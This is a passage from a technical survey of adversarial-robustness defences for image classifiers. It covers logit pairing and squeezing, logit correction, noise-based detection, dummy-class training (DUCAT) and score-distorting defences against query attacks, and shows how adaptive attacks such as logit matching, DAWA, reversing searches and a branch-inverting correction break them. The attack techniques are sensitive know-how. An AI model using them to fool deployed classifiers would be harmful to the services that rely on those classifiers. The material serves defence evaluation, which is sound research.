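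They also tried SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs. The squeezed MNIST network kept 54.1% accuracy under one run of SPSA, compared with 5.0% under PGD with restarts. Evidently, an attack can get stuck on a bumpy loss surface even when it doesn't use the network's own gradients.

### Pairing or just smaller logits?

Expanding the pairing penalty shows that it does two things at once:

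‖z(x) − z(x′)‖² = ‖z(x)‖² + ‖z(x′)‖² − 2 z(x) · z(x′)

The first two terms penalise large logits, as squeezing does, and only the last rewards similarity. A network can therefore lower the penalty by shrinking its logits, without making those of the two images any more alike relative to their size. Halving every logit in the example above reduces the penalty from 13 to 3.25.

Summers and Dinneen (2019) made this argument in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* and tested it on CIFAR-10. Pairing reduced the variance of the logits from 8.31 to 4.02. When they added squeezing to adversarial training in place of pairing, they got slightly more than half of pairing's improvement under a ten-step PGD attack. Combining squeezing with pairing made the result worse than pairing alone. Much of the measured benefit therefore seems to come from restraining the logits, but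 a ten-step attack cannot show whether that benefit is robustness or masking.

Their stronger tests, at ε = 0.03, partly answer the question. The defence in the last row combines adversarial training with label smoothing, blended training images and a penalty that controls similarity and logit size separately. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | SPSA |
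|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing only | 86.9 | 34.4 | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| Adversarial training | 75.8 | 45.3 | 45.2 | 45.4 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 74.0 | 48.5 | 48.3 | 46.1 |
| Combined method | 68.5 | 51.0 | 51.1 | 47.9 |

Pairing leads adversarial training by 3.1 points under 1,000 steps of PGD but by only 0.7 points under SPSA, which is seven images in the sample of 1,000 used for that attack. Summers and Dinneen conclude that pairing and their own method probably mask gradients to some extent, which extra PGD steps do not reveal, but that some of the gain is real. The combined method has a larger lead but loses more than seven points of ordinary accuracy.

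Why might smaller logits help at all, given that rescaling them changes no label? Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, use a linear approximation to estimate the smallest L∞ change that moves an image from its correct class s to class i:

ε ≈ (zₛ − zᵢ) / ‖∇zₛ − ∇zᵢ‖₁

The denominator sums the absolute differences between the two logits' gradients over all pixel values. With a lead of 3 and a sum of 100, the estimate is 0.03. Halving every logit gives 1.5/50, which is still 0.03. To raise the estimate, training must therefore shrink the gradients by a larger proportion than the lead, and Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training does this. They proposed getting the same effect with less computation by combining noise with squeezing or label smoothing, and reported about 50% white-box accuracy on CIFAR-10, against about 47% for adversarial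 training.

But the formula uses the gradient at the image itself. If training flattens the surface there but leaves it steep nearby, the estimate is too high, and an attack with few steps may fail for the same reason. Mosbach and colleagues also trained their squeezed networks with noise, and those networks failed.

Label smoothing has a similar record. It lowers the training target for the correct class from 1 to, say, 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 among the other classes, which discourages large gaps between logits. As the table shows, most of its apparent robustness disappeared when the attack ran for longer. On CIFAR-100, 20 steps reduced accuracy to 0.2%. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) likewise found that larger steps, restarts and different starting points overcome it. Moderate smoothing may still help during adversarial training. *Guidance Through Surrogate*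 (2022) cites evidence for this, but shows that smoothing can also mask gradients and inflate the measured robustness.

### Recovering the label from the logits

Li, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits*, trained a second network to correct an ImageNet classifier's answers after an attack. This network had one hidden layer of 10,000 neurons and was trained on the classifier's 1,000 logits for both unaltered and attacked images, predicting the correct label from those logits alone.

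At ε = 16/255, ten steps of PGD reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy to 0%, and the corrector raised it to 72.39%. On unaltered images, the corrector lowered accuracy only from 76.13% to 73.85%. But its success depended on the attack it had trained on. The next table shows the percentage of labels that were right after correction, for 1,000 images that the ResNet-50 had originally classified correctly.

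| Attack used in the test | Corrector trained on PGD | Corrector trained on DeepFool | Corrector trained on Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 75.4 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| DeepFool | 54.5 | 76.1 | 73.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 10.3 | 19.2 | 66.8 |

The corrector seems to have learned patterns specific to particular attacks. For another classifier, DenseNet-121, it was right on 88.29% of attacked images but only 72.20% of unaltered ones. PGD uses the correct label to compute its changes, so the altered logits may indicate which label that was. This could explain the higher accuracy on attacked images, which would be strange if the attack had only destroyed information.

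Li and colleagues also found that the corrector relied heavily on a few classes, whatever the image showed. For PGD, the most influential class was often "manhole cover". When they lowered the logits of the ten most important classes by 20, correction almost always failed. They changed the logits directly rather than attacking the image, but the result suggests what an attacker could aim for.

They did not test an attack designed against the corrector, and left open whether any attack could evade it. An attacker who knows the corrector can treat it as two more layers of the classifier and run PGD on the combined network. Training also cannot help if an adversarial image of a cat has exactly the same logits as an ordinary photograph of a dog, because any method that uses only the logits must give both the same label.

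### The Odds are Odd

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, tested for adversarial examples by adding random noise to the image and measuring how the logits changed. They expected an ordinary image's logits to stay fairly stable. An adversarial perturbation is finely tuned, so noise should partly undo it and move the logits back towards the true class. Noise rarely moves them far enough to restore the correct label, so the test uses the direction of the change.

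For an image that the network assigns to class y, the test works as follows:

1. Measure the lead of y over each other class i, which is z_y − zᵢ.
2. Add many different noise patterns to the image and compute the average lead again.
3. Subtract the average lead with noise from the lead without noise.
4. Adjust the result for what is normal for that pair of classes, and reject the image if it exceeds a threshold for any i.

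The class that exceeds its threshold by the most also serves as a guess at the true label. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the test detected 99.1% of PGD examples and wrongly flagged 0.2% of unaltered images. A version that also corrected labels, using an additional classifier trained on attacked images, was 92.7% accurate under the PGD attack.

Roth and colleagues tested their defence against an attacker who knows about it, using an EOT attack that runs PGD on the average loss over 100 noisy copies of the image. The test still detected 71.4% of the resulting adversarial examples, with a false alarm rate of 4.5%, and they concluded that even an informed attacker could not evade it.

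### Matching an ordinary image's logits

Tramèr and colleagues looked separately at the two quantities that the test subtracts. An adversarial image passes if its lead is about as large as an ordinary image's and survives noise about as well. Standard attacks fail to meet one of these conditions. The invented numbers below show how, using a threshold of 3 and ignoring the adjustment in step 4.

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Difference | Result |
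|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 8 | 7 | 1 | Accepted |
| PGD | 30 | 18 | 12 | Rejected |
| Carlini-Wagner, smallest change | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 | Rejected |
| PGD with EOT | 40 | 32 | 8 | Rejected |
| Logit matching with EOT | 8 | 7 | 1 | Accepted |

PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so the model classifies its images with abnormally high confidence. An attack that seeks the smallest change stops just across the decision boundary, where a little noise can push the image back. EOT makes PGD's images more robust to noise, but the model's confidence in them remains abnormally high. EOT was a suitable technique, but Roth and colleagues had used it with the wrong objective.

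The remedy is to aim for ordinary logits instead of a high loss. Tramèr and colleagues picked an unaltered image xₜ from another class and used PGD to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

This attack always fooled the classifier, and the test detected 17% of the adversarial images. A version of the test that needed more computation, with ten sources of noise and thousands of noisy copies per image, detected 10%. Tramèr and colleagues then applied EOT to the matching objective, so that the logits also stayed close to the target under noise. The attack still fooled the classifier every time, and detection fell to 0%, below the false alarm rate.

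Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently found much the same attack. They used each class's average logits as the target, computed separately for unaltered and noisy images. At thresholds that flagged 5% of unaltered images, the test flagged at most 2.2% of their adversarial images at any of four noise levels.

They also tried to make the idea work by training a neural network to detect attacks from the same logits. After training on examples of the new attack, it detected 62.7% of them. But when they changed the attack to fool both the detector and the classifier, detection fell to 1.7%. After 25 rounds of attacking the detector and retraining it, a fresh attack still reduced detection to 2.9%. This suggests that logit correction may also be vulnerable, because it learns from recorded attacks in much the same way.

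Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logit statistics cannot be used to detect adversarial examples, but they tested only one ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues point out that matching another image's logits with a small perturbation is much harder when the classifier is adversarially trained, and they leave open how well the test would work on such a network.

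## Adding dummy classes to the output layer

DUCAT, short for dummy classes-based adversarial training, doubles the classifier's outputs by pairing each real class with a dummy class. Training steers adversarial examples into the dummy classes, and when the dummy class for "cat" has the largest logit, the classifier predicts "cat". Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, reported 58.61% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. An attack designed for dummy classes later reduced this to 29.52%, well below what the same training achieves without dummy classes.

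### The reason for the extra classes

Adversarial training makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. A ResNet-18 can reach about 95% on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training, but Wang and colleagues measured 82.92% after adversarial training with PGD. They attribute the drop to the training target, which gives an adversarial image of a cat the same label as the original photograph. They think this target is too hard for the network to learn and complicates its decision boundaries.

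Their evidence comes from four networks that they trained with different forms of adversarial training and then attacked with PGD. For more than 80% of the test images, either all four networks resisted the attack or all four failed. Up to 40% of the adversarial examples always succeeded. But this overlap shows only that the same images are hard for all four networks. Those images might lie close to another class, in which case a new output would not make them safer. Two of DUCAT's designers later gave a different account in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned but Boundary Says Sorry* (2025). They argue that the adversarial examples that still succeed are already better learned than those the network resists, judged by how consistently the network perceives them.

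### How DUCAT trains and answers

Let pₛ be the probability that the network gives to the correct class s, and qₛ the probability of its dummy class. The softmax covers all the outputs, so there are 20 on CIFAR-10. For each image x, DUCAT computes an adversarial example x′ with ten steps of PGD and adjusts the weights to lower

α · [−β₁ log pₛ(x) − (1 − β₁) log qₛ(x)] + (1 − α) · [−β₂ log qₛ(x′) − (1 − β₂) log pₛ(x′)]

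The first bracket concerns the unaltered image and the second the adversarial one. Wang and colleagues set α = 0.5, β₁ = 0.75 and β₂ = 1, which simplifies the loss to

−½ · [0.75 log pₛ(x) + 0.25 log qₛ(x) + log qₛ(x′)]

An unaltered image of a cat should therefore get a probability of 0.75 for "cat" and 0.25 for the cat dummy, while an adversarial image of a cat should get 1 for the cat dummy. At test time the classifier picks the class with the largest of the 20 logits. If that is a dummy class, it outputs the paired real class instead.

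Wang and colleagues also tried all-or-nothing labels for both clean and adversarial images. That network did very well under the ten-step PGD attack used in training but collapsed under AutoAttack. They concluded that it had overfitted to the training attack, so they mixed the labels to link the two classes. With β₂ = 1, however, the adversarial images still have an all-or-nothing label. On CIFAR-10, DUCAT replaces ordinary adversarial training only after 105 of 130 passes through the training data. Starting after 100 passes produced a gap of up to 20 points between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack.

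### DUCAT's own tests

Adding DUCAT to PGD training raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 82.92% to 88.81%, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%. The best of the 18 other methods in the paper's comparison had a robust accuracy of 53.65%. Because both kinds of accuracy improved, Wang and colleagues said they had released the trade-off between them.

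But they assumed that the attacker had the weights and could see the doubled outputs, but did not know the rule that maps dummy classes back to real ones. They argued that white-box knowledge traditionally excludes such a rule because it is not part of the network's computation. They also argued that the defender can shuffle the order of the dummy classes, so that an attacker would have to work out the pairs by querying the system.

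The pairing is hard to keep secret because it is part of the design. An attacker with the weights can also recover it, because the network is trained to assign about a quarter of the probability for an unaltered cat image to the cat dummy. Running a few ordinary photographs of each class through the network should reveal every pair.

The paper includes one test meant to get around the dummy classes, a ten-step targeted PGD attack towards a randomly chosen real or dummy class. PGD training with DUCAT kept 70.23% accuracy with real targets and 70.77% with dummy targets, compared with 65.10% under untargeted PGD. Wang and colleagues concluded that an attacker would do better with the untargeted attack.

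One random target is an easy test, since an image may resist that target and still be vulnerable to another. Even on this test, the DUCAT network did slightly worse than the network trained without DUCAT, which kept 73.02% accuracy under the same attack with real targets. Under untargeted PGD, the DUCAT network had been 13 points ahead. The targeted attack reduced the DUCAT network's ordinary accuracy by 18.6 points and the other network's by only 9.9.

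At a larger perturbation budget of ε = 32/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.39% without DUCAT and 6.74% with it. Wang and colleagues saw this as a sign that DUCAT generalises well to unfamiliar perturbations, but it could equally mean that the attack kept pushing images into the paired dummy classes.

### How a dummy class absorbs an attack

A classifier with three classes shows the problem. The logits in this table are invented, and the image shows a cat.

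| Output | Unaltered image | After a standard attack | After an attack that allows for the dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Dog | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Bird | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat dummy | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Dog dummy | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Bird dummy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest output | Cat | Cat dummy | Dog |
| Final label | Cat | Cat | Dog |

An untargeted cross-entropy attack pushes each wrong logit up in proportion to its probability. At the start, softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.71, the cat dummy 0.26, and the other four outputs less than 0.03 combined, so about 91% of the upward push goes to the cat dummy.

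By the second column, the final label is still "cat", although the loss for "cat" has risen from 0.34 to 6.0, which makes the attack look successful. The cat dummy now receives about 99% of the upward push, so more steps mostly raise its logit further and do little to get the image classified as a dog.

The gradient here is accurate, unlike in defences that mask it. What is wrong is the attack's objective, which doesn't match the rule that the classifier uses to choose its answer. Let zᵢ be the logit of real class i and dᵢ the logit of its dummy class. A standard attack counts as successful when

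zₛ < the largest of all the other logits, including dₛ

The final label is wrong only when

max(zₛ, dₛ) < the largest zᵢ or dᵢ among the other classes i

In the second column, the standard condition holds because 1 is less than 7. The corrected condition fails there because 7 is greater than 2, but it holds in the third column because 3 is less than 5.

All the attacks in AutoAttack use the standard condition. Targeting a particular class doesn't solve the problem, because AutoAttack's targeted loss rewards scoring the target class above the correct class, not above the correct class's dummy.

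### Including the mapping in the attack

An attacker can correct for this by replacing each pair of outputs, zᵢ and dᵢ, with the larger of the two before computing the loss, so that the attack works on the same classes as the final answer. Levi and Kontorovich (2023) tested a similar defence this way in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, a year before DUCAT. Like DUCAT, their defence doubled the classes and trained the network to favour the new ones for adversarial images. Their network was 95.01% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

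This network kept 50.31% accuracy against AutoAttack when the attack did not account for the mapping. Accuracy fell to 47.82% when the attacker had to guess the mapping, and to 40.08% when the attacker knew it. Ordinary adversarial training kept 51.52% on the same type of network. Levi and Kontorovich thought an attacker who knew the mapping was unrealistic, because a defender could change it at any time, but they still used that attacker for their main results. They presented the method as a way to keep accuracy high on unperturbed images with some robustness, and did not claim to match the most robust networks.

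The dummy classes can also interfere with training. Untargeted PGD may push a training image into its own dummy class, so training used PGD with random targets, excluding both the correct class and its dummy.

The idea of diverting attacks into paired outputs is even older. Lindqvist (2020), in *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail*, trained a network on two copies of each unaltered image, one with its real label and one with a paired label, and added the probabilities of each pair to get the final answer. This version used no adversarial examples in training. It kept 86.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0, more than the 84.3% that an undefended network scored on unaltered images. Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, reported 84.8% for the same kind of test. An attack that looks for the smallest image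 change that alters the label can easily stop at the paired label, which the final sum turns back into the right answer. The training doesn't move the boundaries between real classes, such as cats and dogs, further from the images, so there is little reason to expect real robustness.

### The Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack

In March 2026, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, published an attack on DUCAT that uses the corrected success condition. It tries to lower the logits of both the correct class and its dummy, and gives more weight to whichever is larger:

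w = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · (zₛ − dₛ)))

loss = w · L(correct class) + (1 − w) · L(paired dummy class)

Here L is the cross-entropy loss over all the outputs, and the attack treats w as a constant when it computes the gradient. For the unaltered image above, the "cat" logit is 5 and its dummy's logit is 4. With c = 2, the weights are 0.88 for "cat" and 0.12 for its dummy. If the logits become 1 and 7, nearly all the weight moves to the dummy, and the next step pushes the dummy's logit down instead of up. If the "cat" logit becomes the larger of the two again, the weight shifts back.

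The constant c controls how abruptly the weight shifts. Yu and colleagues found that c ≈ 2 worked best against PGD training with DUCAT. At c = 100, almost all the weight goes to the larger logit, and the attack was weaker.

DAWA also uses the automatic rescaling described earlier for networks with large logits. The basic version takes 100 untargeted steps. A longer version takes 1,000 steps and adds attacks aimed at particular wrong classes and their dummies.

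The next table gives accuracy in per cent at ε = 8/255. MART is a form of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified images. Consistency training encourages the model to give similar outputs for two copies of an image that have been altered differently and then attacked. The column without DUCAT comes from Wang and colleagues.

| Dataset and training | Unaltered images, with DUCAT | AutoAttack, without DUCAT | AutoAttack, with DUCAT | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
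|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 88.81 | 46.74 | 58.61 | 32.01 | 29.52 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 80.65 | 46.70 | 50.18 | 40.65 | 39.83 |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | 89.51 | 47.72 | 57.18 | 34.04 | 31.32 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 70.71 | 25.02 | 25.20 | 16.56 | 10.55 |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 56.73 | 25.00 | 27.44 | 20.92 | 17.33 |
| CIFAR-100, consistency | 72.29 | 25.39 | 25.66 | 19.16 | 14.21 |

On CIFAR-10, three steps of DAWA reduced the accuracy of PGD training with DUCAT more than AutoAttack's 4,900 steps did. DAWA's new objective explains most of this. An attack with the same rescaled cross-entropy and number of steps, but no term for the dummy class, left 65.14% accuracy. The Carlini-Wagner attack left 73.03%, perhaps because its loss pushes only towards the highest-scoring class other than the correct one, which is usually the dummy.

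Yu and colleagues did not report AutoAttack results with the mapping included, so it is unclear how much of the drop that simpler change would have caused. They also did not test DUCAT combined with TRADES, for which the claimed gain was only about half a percentage point, from 47.62% to 48.17%.

The paper's first figure and its table give different accuracies for PGD training with DUCAT on CIFAR-10, and the paper does not explain why. Accuracy is 56.80% in the figure and 58.61% in the table under AutoAttack, 35.60% and 32.01% under the basic attack, and 26.42% and 29.52% under the longer one. The table's AutoAttack and PGD values are identical to the averages over three training runs in the DUCAT paper, so Yu and colleagues may have copied them and measured the other attacks on particular networks. The differences of a few points matter little here, since accuracy falls by about 30 points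 in both versions.

### Robustness compared with ordinary adversarial training

In every row of the table, the network with DUCAT is 7 to 17 points less robust than the one without it. The first was tested with DAWA and the second with AutoAttack, but DAWA's extra term has no purpose on a network without dummy classes. DUCAT's designers do not appear to have published a reply.

A flaw in the training probably contributes to the loss. Whether the attack used in training covers all the outputs or only the real classes, it isn't designed to lower the dummy's logit. So the network is trained on few images that it classifies as neither the correct class nor its dummy, which are the images that DAWA finds.

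DUCAT still trades accuracy under attack for higher accuracy on unaltered images, and this trade-off looks poor next to other methods in Wang and colleagues' own comparison. One such method, VFD, uses an ordinarily trained network to guide adversarial training. With the same type of network, it reached 88.30% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 46.60% under AutoAttack, compared with 88.81% and 29.52% for DUCAT. However, the comparison did not include an attack designed specifically for VFD.

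## Altering output scores to mislead query attacks

DUCAT changed the classifier's outputs and needed new training. A less demanding kind of defence does not change the network or its labels, and alters only the scores that a hosted classifier returns. It can help only against attackers who have to learn from those scores. The first results against such attackers looked excellent, but attackers who change the direction of their search have since undone much of the gain.

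### A narrower threat model

Suppose a company runs a classifier on its own servers and returns a score for every class. An attacker can't see the model's weights and can send only a limited number of queries, with the limit set between 1,000 and 10,000 per image in most published tests. Attacks that use the scores are called score-based, and they usually need far fewer queries than label-only attacks, which use only the predicted class.

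*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) compared a label-only attack with the score-based Square Attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, using an L2 budget of 1.5. After 2,500 queries per image, the network's accuracy was 94.10% under the label-only attack and 0.31% under Square Attack. Depriving an attacker of useful scores can therefore greatly increase the number of queries an attack needs.

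### How Square Attack works

*Square Attack* (2019) introduced the random search that AutoAttack includes. The search is designed to reduce the correct class's lead, which is its logit minus the largest other logit.

For an L∞ budget, the main loop, which *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) also describes, runs as follows:

1. Send the current image and compute the lead from the returned scores.
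2. Pick a square patch at a random position. On CIFAR-10 the first patches typically cover 5% of the image, or about 7 × 7 pixels, and later ones are smaller.
3. In each colour channel, set the whole patch to the original values plus ε or minus ε, choosing the sign at random.
4. Send the altered image. Keep the change if the lead fell, and otherwise undo it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the lead is negative, which means the label is wrong, or the queries run out.

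Only the comparison in step 4 guides the search. If the service reports a higher lead whenever the true lead falls, the attack discards changes that help it and keeps ones that set it back.

### Adversarial Attack on Attackers

Chen and colleagues built their defence, AAA, on this weakness. It divides the possible leads into intervals of length τ = 6 and distorts the lead within each one. If l is the true lead and c is the centre of its interval, the two versions aim to return

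AAA-linear: c − (l − c)

AAA-sine: l − 0.7τ · sin(2π(l − c)/τ)

The table applies both formulas to some example leads.

| True lead | AAA-linear | AAA-sine |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11 | 10.6 |
| 5.9 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 4.3 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.7 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.6 |

For an image with a true lead of 5, AAA-linear returns a lead of 1. Square Attack rejects a change that lowers the true lead to 4.3, because the returned lead rises to 1.7. It accepts a change that raises the true lead to 5.9, because the returned lead falls to 0.1. The search therefore raises the true lead to the top of the interval and can then escape only with a single change large enough to alter the label.

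AAA produces these leads by adjusting the logits with up to 100 steps of gradient descent, which adds about 0.15 milliseconds per image. The same procedure pulls the top class's probability towards a calibrated value, one that matches how often the network is right. This lowered the average calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 3.52% to 2.46%.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent for CIFAR-10 networks under Square Attack at ε = 8/255.

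| Defence | Unaltered images | After 100 queries | After 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.78 | 39.38 | 0.09 |
| Random noise added to the image | 91.05 | 60.83 | 49.15 |
| Adversarial training | 87.02 | 78.30 | 67.44 |
| AAA-linear | 94.84 | 81.36 | 80.59 |
| Adversarial training with AAA-linear | 87.02 | 80.80 | 80.13 |

AAA-linear appears to beat adversarial training without any loss of ordinary accuracy, but AAA only makes adversarial examples harder to find, whereas adversarial training removes some of them. QueryNet, a stronger attack that trains substitute models on the service's answers, reduced AAA-linear's accuracy under attack to 49.63%.

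Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the defence. When attackers kept changes that raised the lead in the returned scores, AAA-linear's accuracy fell from 81.36% to 57.31%. AAA-sine, which was designed to resist this attack, kept 76.41% accuracy. These tests stopped at 100 queries, whereas the main tests used up to 2,500.

### Reversing direction when the search stalls

AAA-sine's curve rises in some places and falls in others, so an attacker who always searches in one direction gets stuck. Two papers from 2026 describe the same remedy, switching between lowering and raising the returned lead whenever progress stops.

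In the table above, an ordinary search against AAA-sine stalls at a true lead of about 4.3, where the returned lead is 0.2. The attacker then starts accepting steps that increase the returned lead, which climbs to 5.8 as the true lead falls from 4.3 to 1.7. When it stops climbing, the attacker goes back to accepting decreases and follows the curve down to zero. The attacker wastes some steps, because raising the true lead from 4.3 also raises the returned lead.

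*Random Logit Scaling* calls this PendulumAttack. Its tests used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, ε = 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. Against AAA-sine, ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 45.80% of images. PendulumAttack, switching after ten failed attempts, succeeded on 81.42%, but the average number of queries per success rose from 115 to 2,946. Attacks on the undefended network succeeded on every image, also with an average of 115 queries, so a successful attack on AAA-sine still took about 26 times as many queries.

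Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, tested the idea on three ImageNet networks, using 1,000 images that each network had classified correctly, ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries. The table gives the remaining accuracy in per cent. "Annealing" is a variant that sometimes accepts a worse candidate at random. The last column shows results for their own defence.

| Network | Search | No defence | AAA-sine | AAA-linear | Dashed Line Defense |
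|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | Ordinary | 1.6 | 52.4 | 73.4 | 72.3 |
| | Reversing | 5.9 | 36.8 | 22.2 | 71.9 |
| | Annealing | 58.1 | 55.9 | 61.9 | 60.9 |
| RegNet-Y | Ordinary | 3.1 | 61.7 | 79.9 | 76.4 |
| | Reversing | 6.9 | 41.5 | 17.5 | 77.7 |
| | Annealing | 61.5 | 62.6 | 68.5 | 66.3 |
| MaxViT-T | Ordinary | 15.1 | 70.5 | 91.9 | 91.0 |
| | Reversing | 39.1 | 56.3 | 40.6 | 90.9 |
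| | Annealing | 78.0 | 77.3 | 82.2 | 81.4 |

Reversing cost AAA-linear between 51 and 62 points. AAA-sine held up better but still lost 14 to 20.

### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues concluded that any smooth curve gives a reversing attacker a slope to follow, so they made theirs jump. Within an interval that starts at b, their defence returns one of two values:

high: b + hτ + (1 − h)(l − b)

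low: b + hτ − h(l − b)

They set τ = 6 and h = 0.3, and alternate between the two formulas in bands 0.12 wide. The model returns true leads of 5.1, 5.0, 4.9 and 4.75 as 5.37, 0.30, 5.23 and 0.38. An attack that accepts only decreases gets stuck at 5.0, because every smaller true lead in the interval returns more than 0.30. If the attacker switches to accepting increases, the formula with the higher outputs leads the attack to accept changes that raise the true lead.

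They also proved a bound for a version that picks the branch at random, with probability p for the high one. If the true lead starts at τ or more and no step changes it by as much as ε (here an amount of lead, not a perturbation budget), an ordinary search with unlimited queries succeeds with a probability of at most

p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋

With p = 0.5, τ = 6 and ε = 0.5, this is about 0.05%. The assumptions evidently fail for many real images, since the ordinary search beat the randomised version on about 30% of WideResNet-50 images.

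Of the searches Fu and colleagues tried, annealing did the most damage to their defence, and they treat its result as the worst case. But annealing is a weak attack even on undefended networks. It left the undefended RegNet-Y with 61.5% accuracy, whereas ordinary Square Attack reduced it to 3.1%. At its starting temperature of 25, annealing accepts a candidate whose lead is 5 points worse with probability exp(−5/25), or 82%, so at first it barely uses the scores.

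A much better attack follows from the formulas themselves. With b = 0, the low branch returns only values up to 1.8 and the high branch only values above 1.8, and the same split recurs in every interval. An attacker who knows τ and h can therefore tell which branch produced a returned lead and recover the true one:

- If the returned lead exceeds b by r, and r is more than 1.8, the true lead is b + (r − 1.8)/0.7.
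- Otherwise the true lead is b + (1.8 − r)/0.3.

The correction turns a returned lead of 5.23 into 4.9, and one of 0.30 into 5.0. The attacker doesn't need to know where the bands lie. Square Attack then effectively faces the undefended network. Fu and colleagues did not test this. They argue that the attacker cannot tell the branches apart, but that could be true only while τ and h stay secret.

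### Random scaling and gradient confusion

*Random Logit Scaling* proposes both a defence and an attack. The defence multiplies all the logits by a new random number for each query, for example one between 0.5 and 1,000. A small multiplier can make an unhelpful change to the input appear to help the attack. On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced Square Attack's success from 100% to 43.05%, but success rose to 73.24% when the attacker averaged the answers to 100 queries at every step.

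The paper's adaptive test used only averaging, which needs repeated queries to remove the multiplier. An attacker can remove it with one query, because the service in the paper's threat model returns the scaled logits. Dividing the lead by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, as AutoAttack's scale-free loss does, cancels the multiplier.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, proposed a defence without randomness, so that averaging would not help. AAA bends the lead without regard to how the network responds to pixels. Gradient confusion takes this response into account:

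1. Compute the probabilities and the derivative of every logit with respect to every pixel.
2. Work out how the returned scores would have to vary for the attacker's estimated gradient to oppose the true one.
3. Search for probabilities that come close to this, with a total change of at most 0.5.
4. Rescale them to add up to 1, and restore the original top class if it has changed.

This adds about 15% to the running time. To simplify step 2, Javeri and colleagues assume that the altered logits respond to the pixels almost as the original ones do, because the values are close. This assumption is shaky because the defence is designed to change the gradient while keeping the values close.

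On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.05 and 1,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded on 30.71% of images against this defence, 43.41% against AAA-sine and 99.38% with no defence. The angle between the gradient implied by the altered scores and the true gradient averaged 25 to 28 degrees over ten of the images. For small steps, an angle of 28 degrees makes a random search misjudge about 28/180, or 16%, of its candidates. A search that judges most candidates correctly should still make progress, so the angle alone probably does not explain the drop in Square Attack's success rate.

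The adaptive tests were weak because neither attack made use of how gradient confusion chooses its scores. Javeri and colleagues tried averaging and PendulumAttack on ViT-B/16, an ImageNet network. These succeeded on 24.04% and 30.12% of images, less often than ordinary Square Attack, which succeeded on 33.83%. Averaging ten answers gives no new information, since the defence returns the same scores each time a query is repeated, and PendulumAttack was designed for AAA-sine's curve.

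### What a higher query cost is worth

These defences leave every label unchanged, so they don't remove any adversarial examples. An attacker with the weights can ignore the altered scores. Transfer attacks, which fooled the commercial chatbots described earlier, don't need the scores either. Chen and colleagues say that AAA does not address white-box, transfer or label-only attacks, and warn that it would misleadingly raise a network's AutoAttack result.

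At best, such a defence forces an attacker without the weights to use transfer or label-only attacks. A service could achieve that more simply by returning only the label, so altered scores are worthwhile only if users need scores and can still trust them. AAA improved calibration, but random scaling raised the average calibration error from 2.7% to at least 4.0%. Gradient confusion changed the probabilities for an ImageNet image by a total of 0.58 on average, equivalent to moving 29 percentage points from some classes to others.

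Increasing the number of queries an attack needs can still help a company that charges for queries, limits them or looks for suspicious runs of similar images. An attack that needs 3,000 queries is easier to notice than one that needs 100. The claim should then be that the defence makes attacks need more queries, not that it improves robust accuracy, and it should state a number of queries and hold against the best known search.

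Independent researchers have tested AAA and broken much of its protection. No independent group appears to have published a test of any of the three defences proposed in 2026. Javeri and colleagues tested random scaling, but their paper and the random scaling paper share an author, AmirMahdi Sadeghzadeh. They did not test Dashed Line Defense.

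## JPEG, wavelet and Fourier filtering of the input

Altering a classifier's scores does nothing against an attacker who has the weights. Designers hoped to stop such attackers too by filtering the perturbation out of the image before it reaches the network. They borrowed their filters from image compression and noise removal, which discard fine detail that people barely notice. Adversarial perturbations often look like fine noise, and filtering removes many of those that attackers compute without accounting for the filter. But attackers who include the filter in their calculations have usually found perturbations that pass through it.

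### The transforms and the shared recipe

A transform rewrites an image as a list of coefficients, each measuring how much of a particular pattern the image contains. In the Fourier transform, the patterns are waves that extend across the whole image. Low-frequency waves describe broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves describe edges, fine texture and noise.

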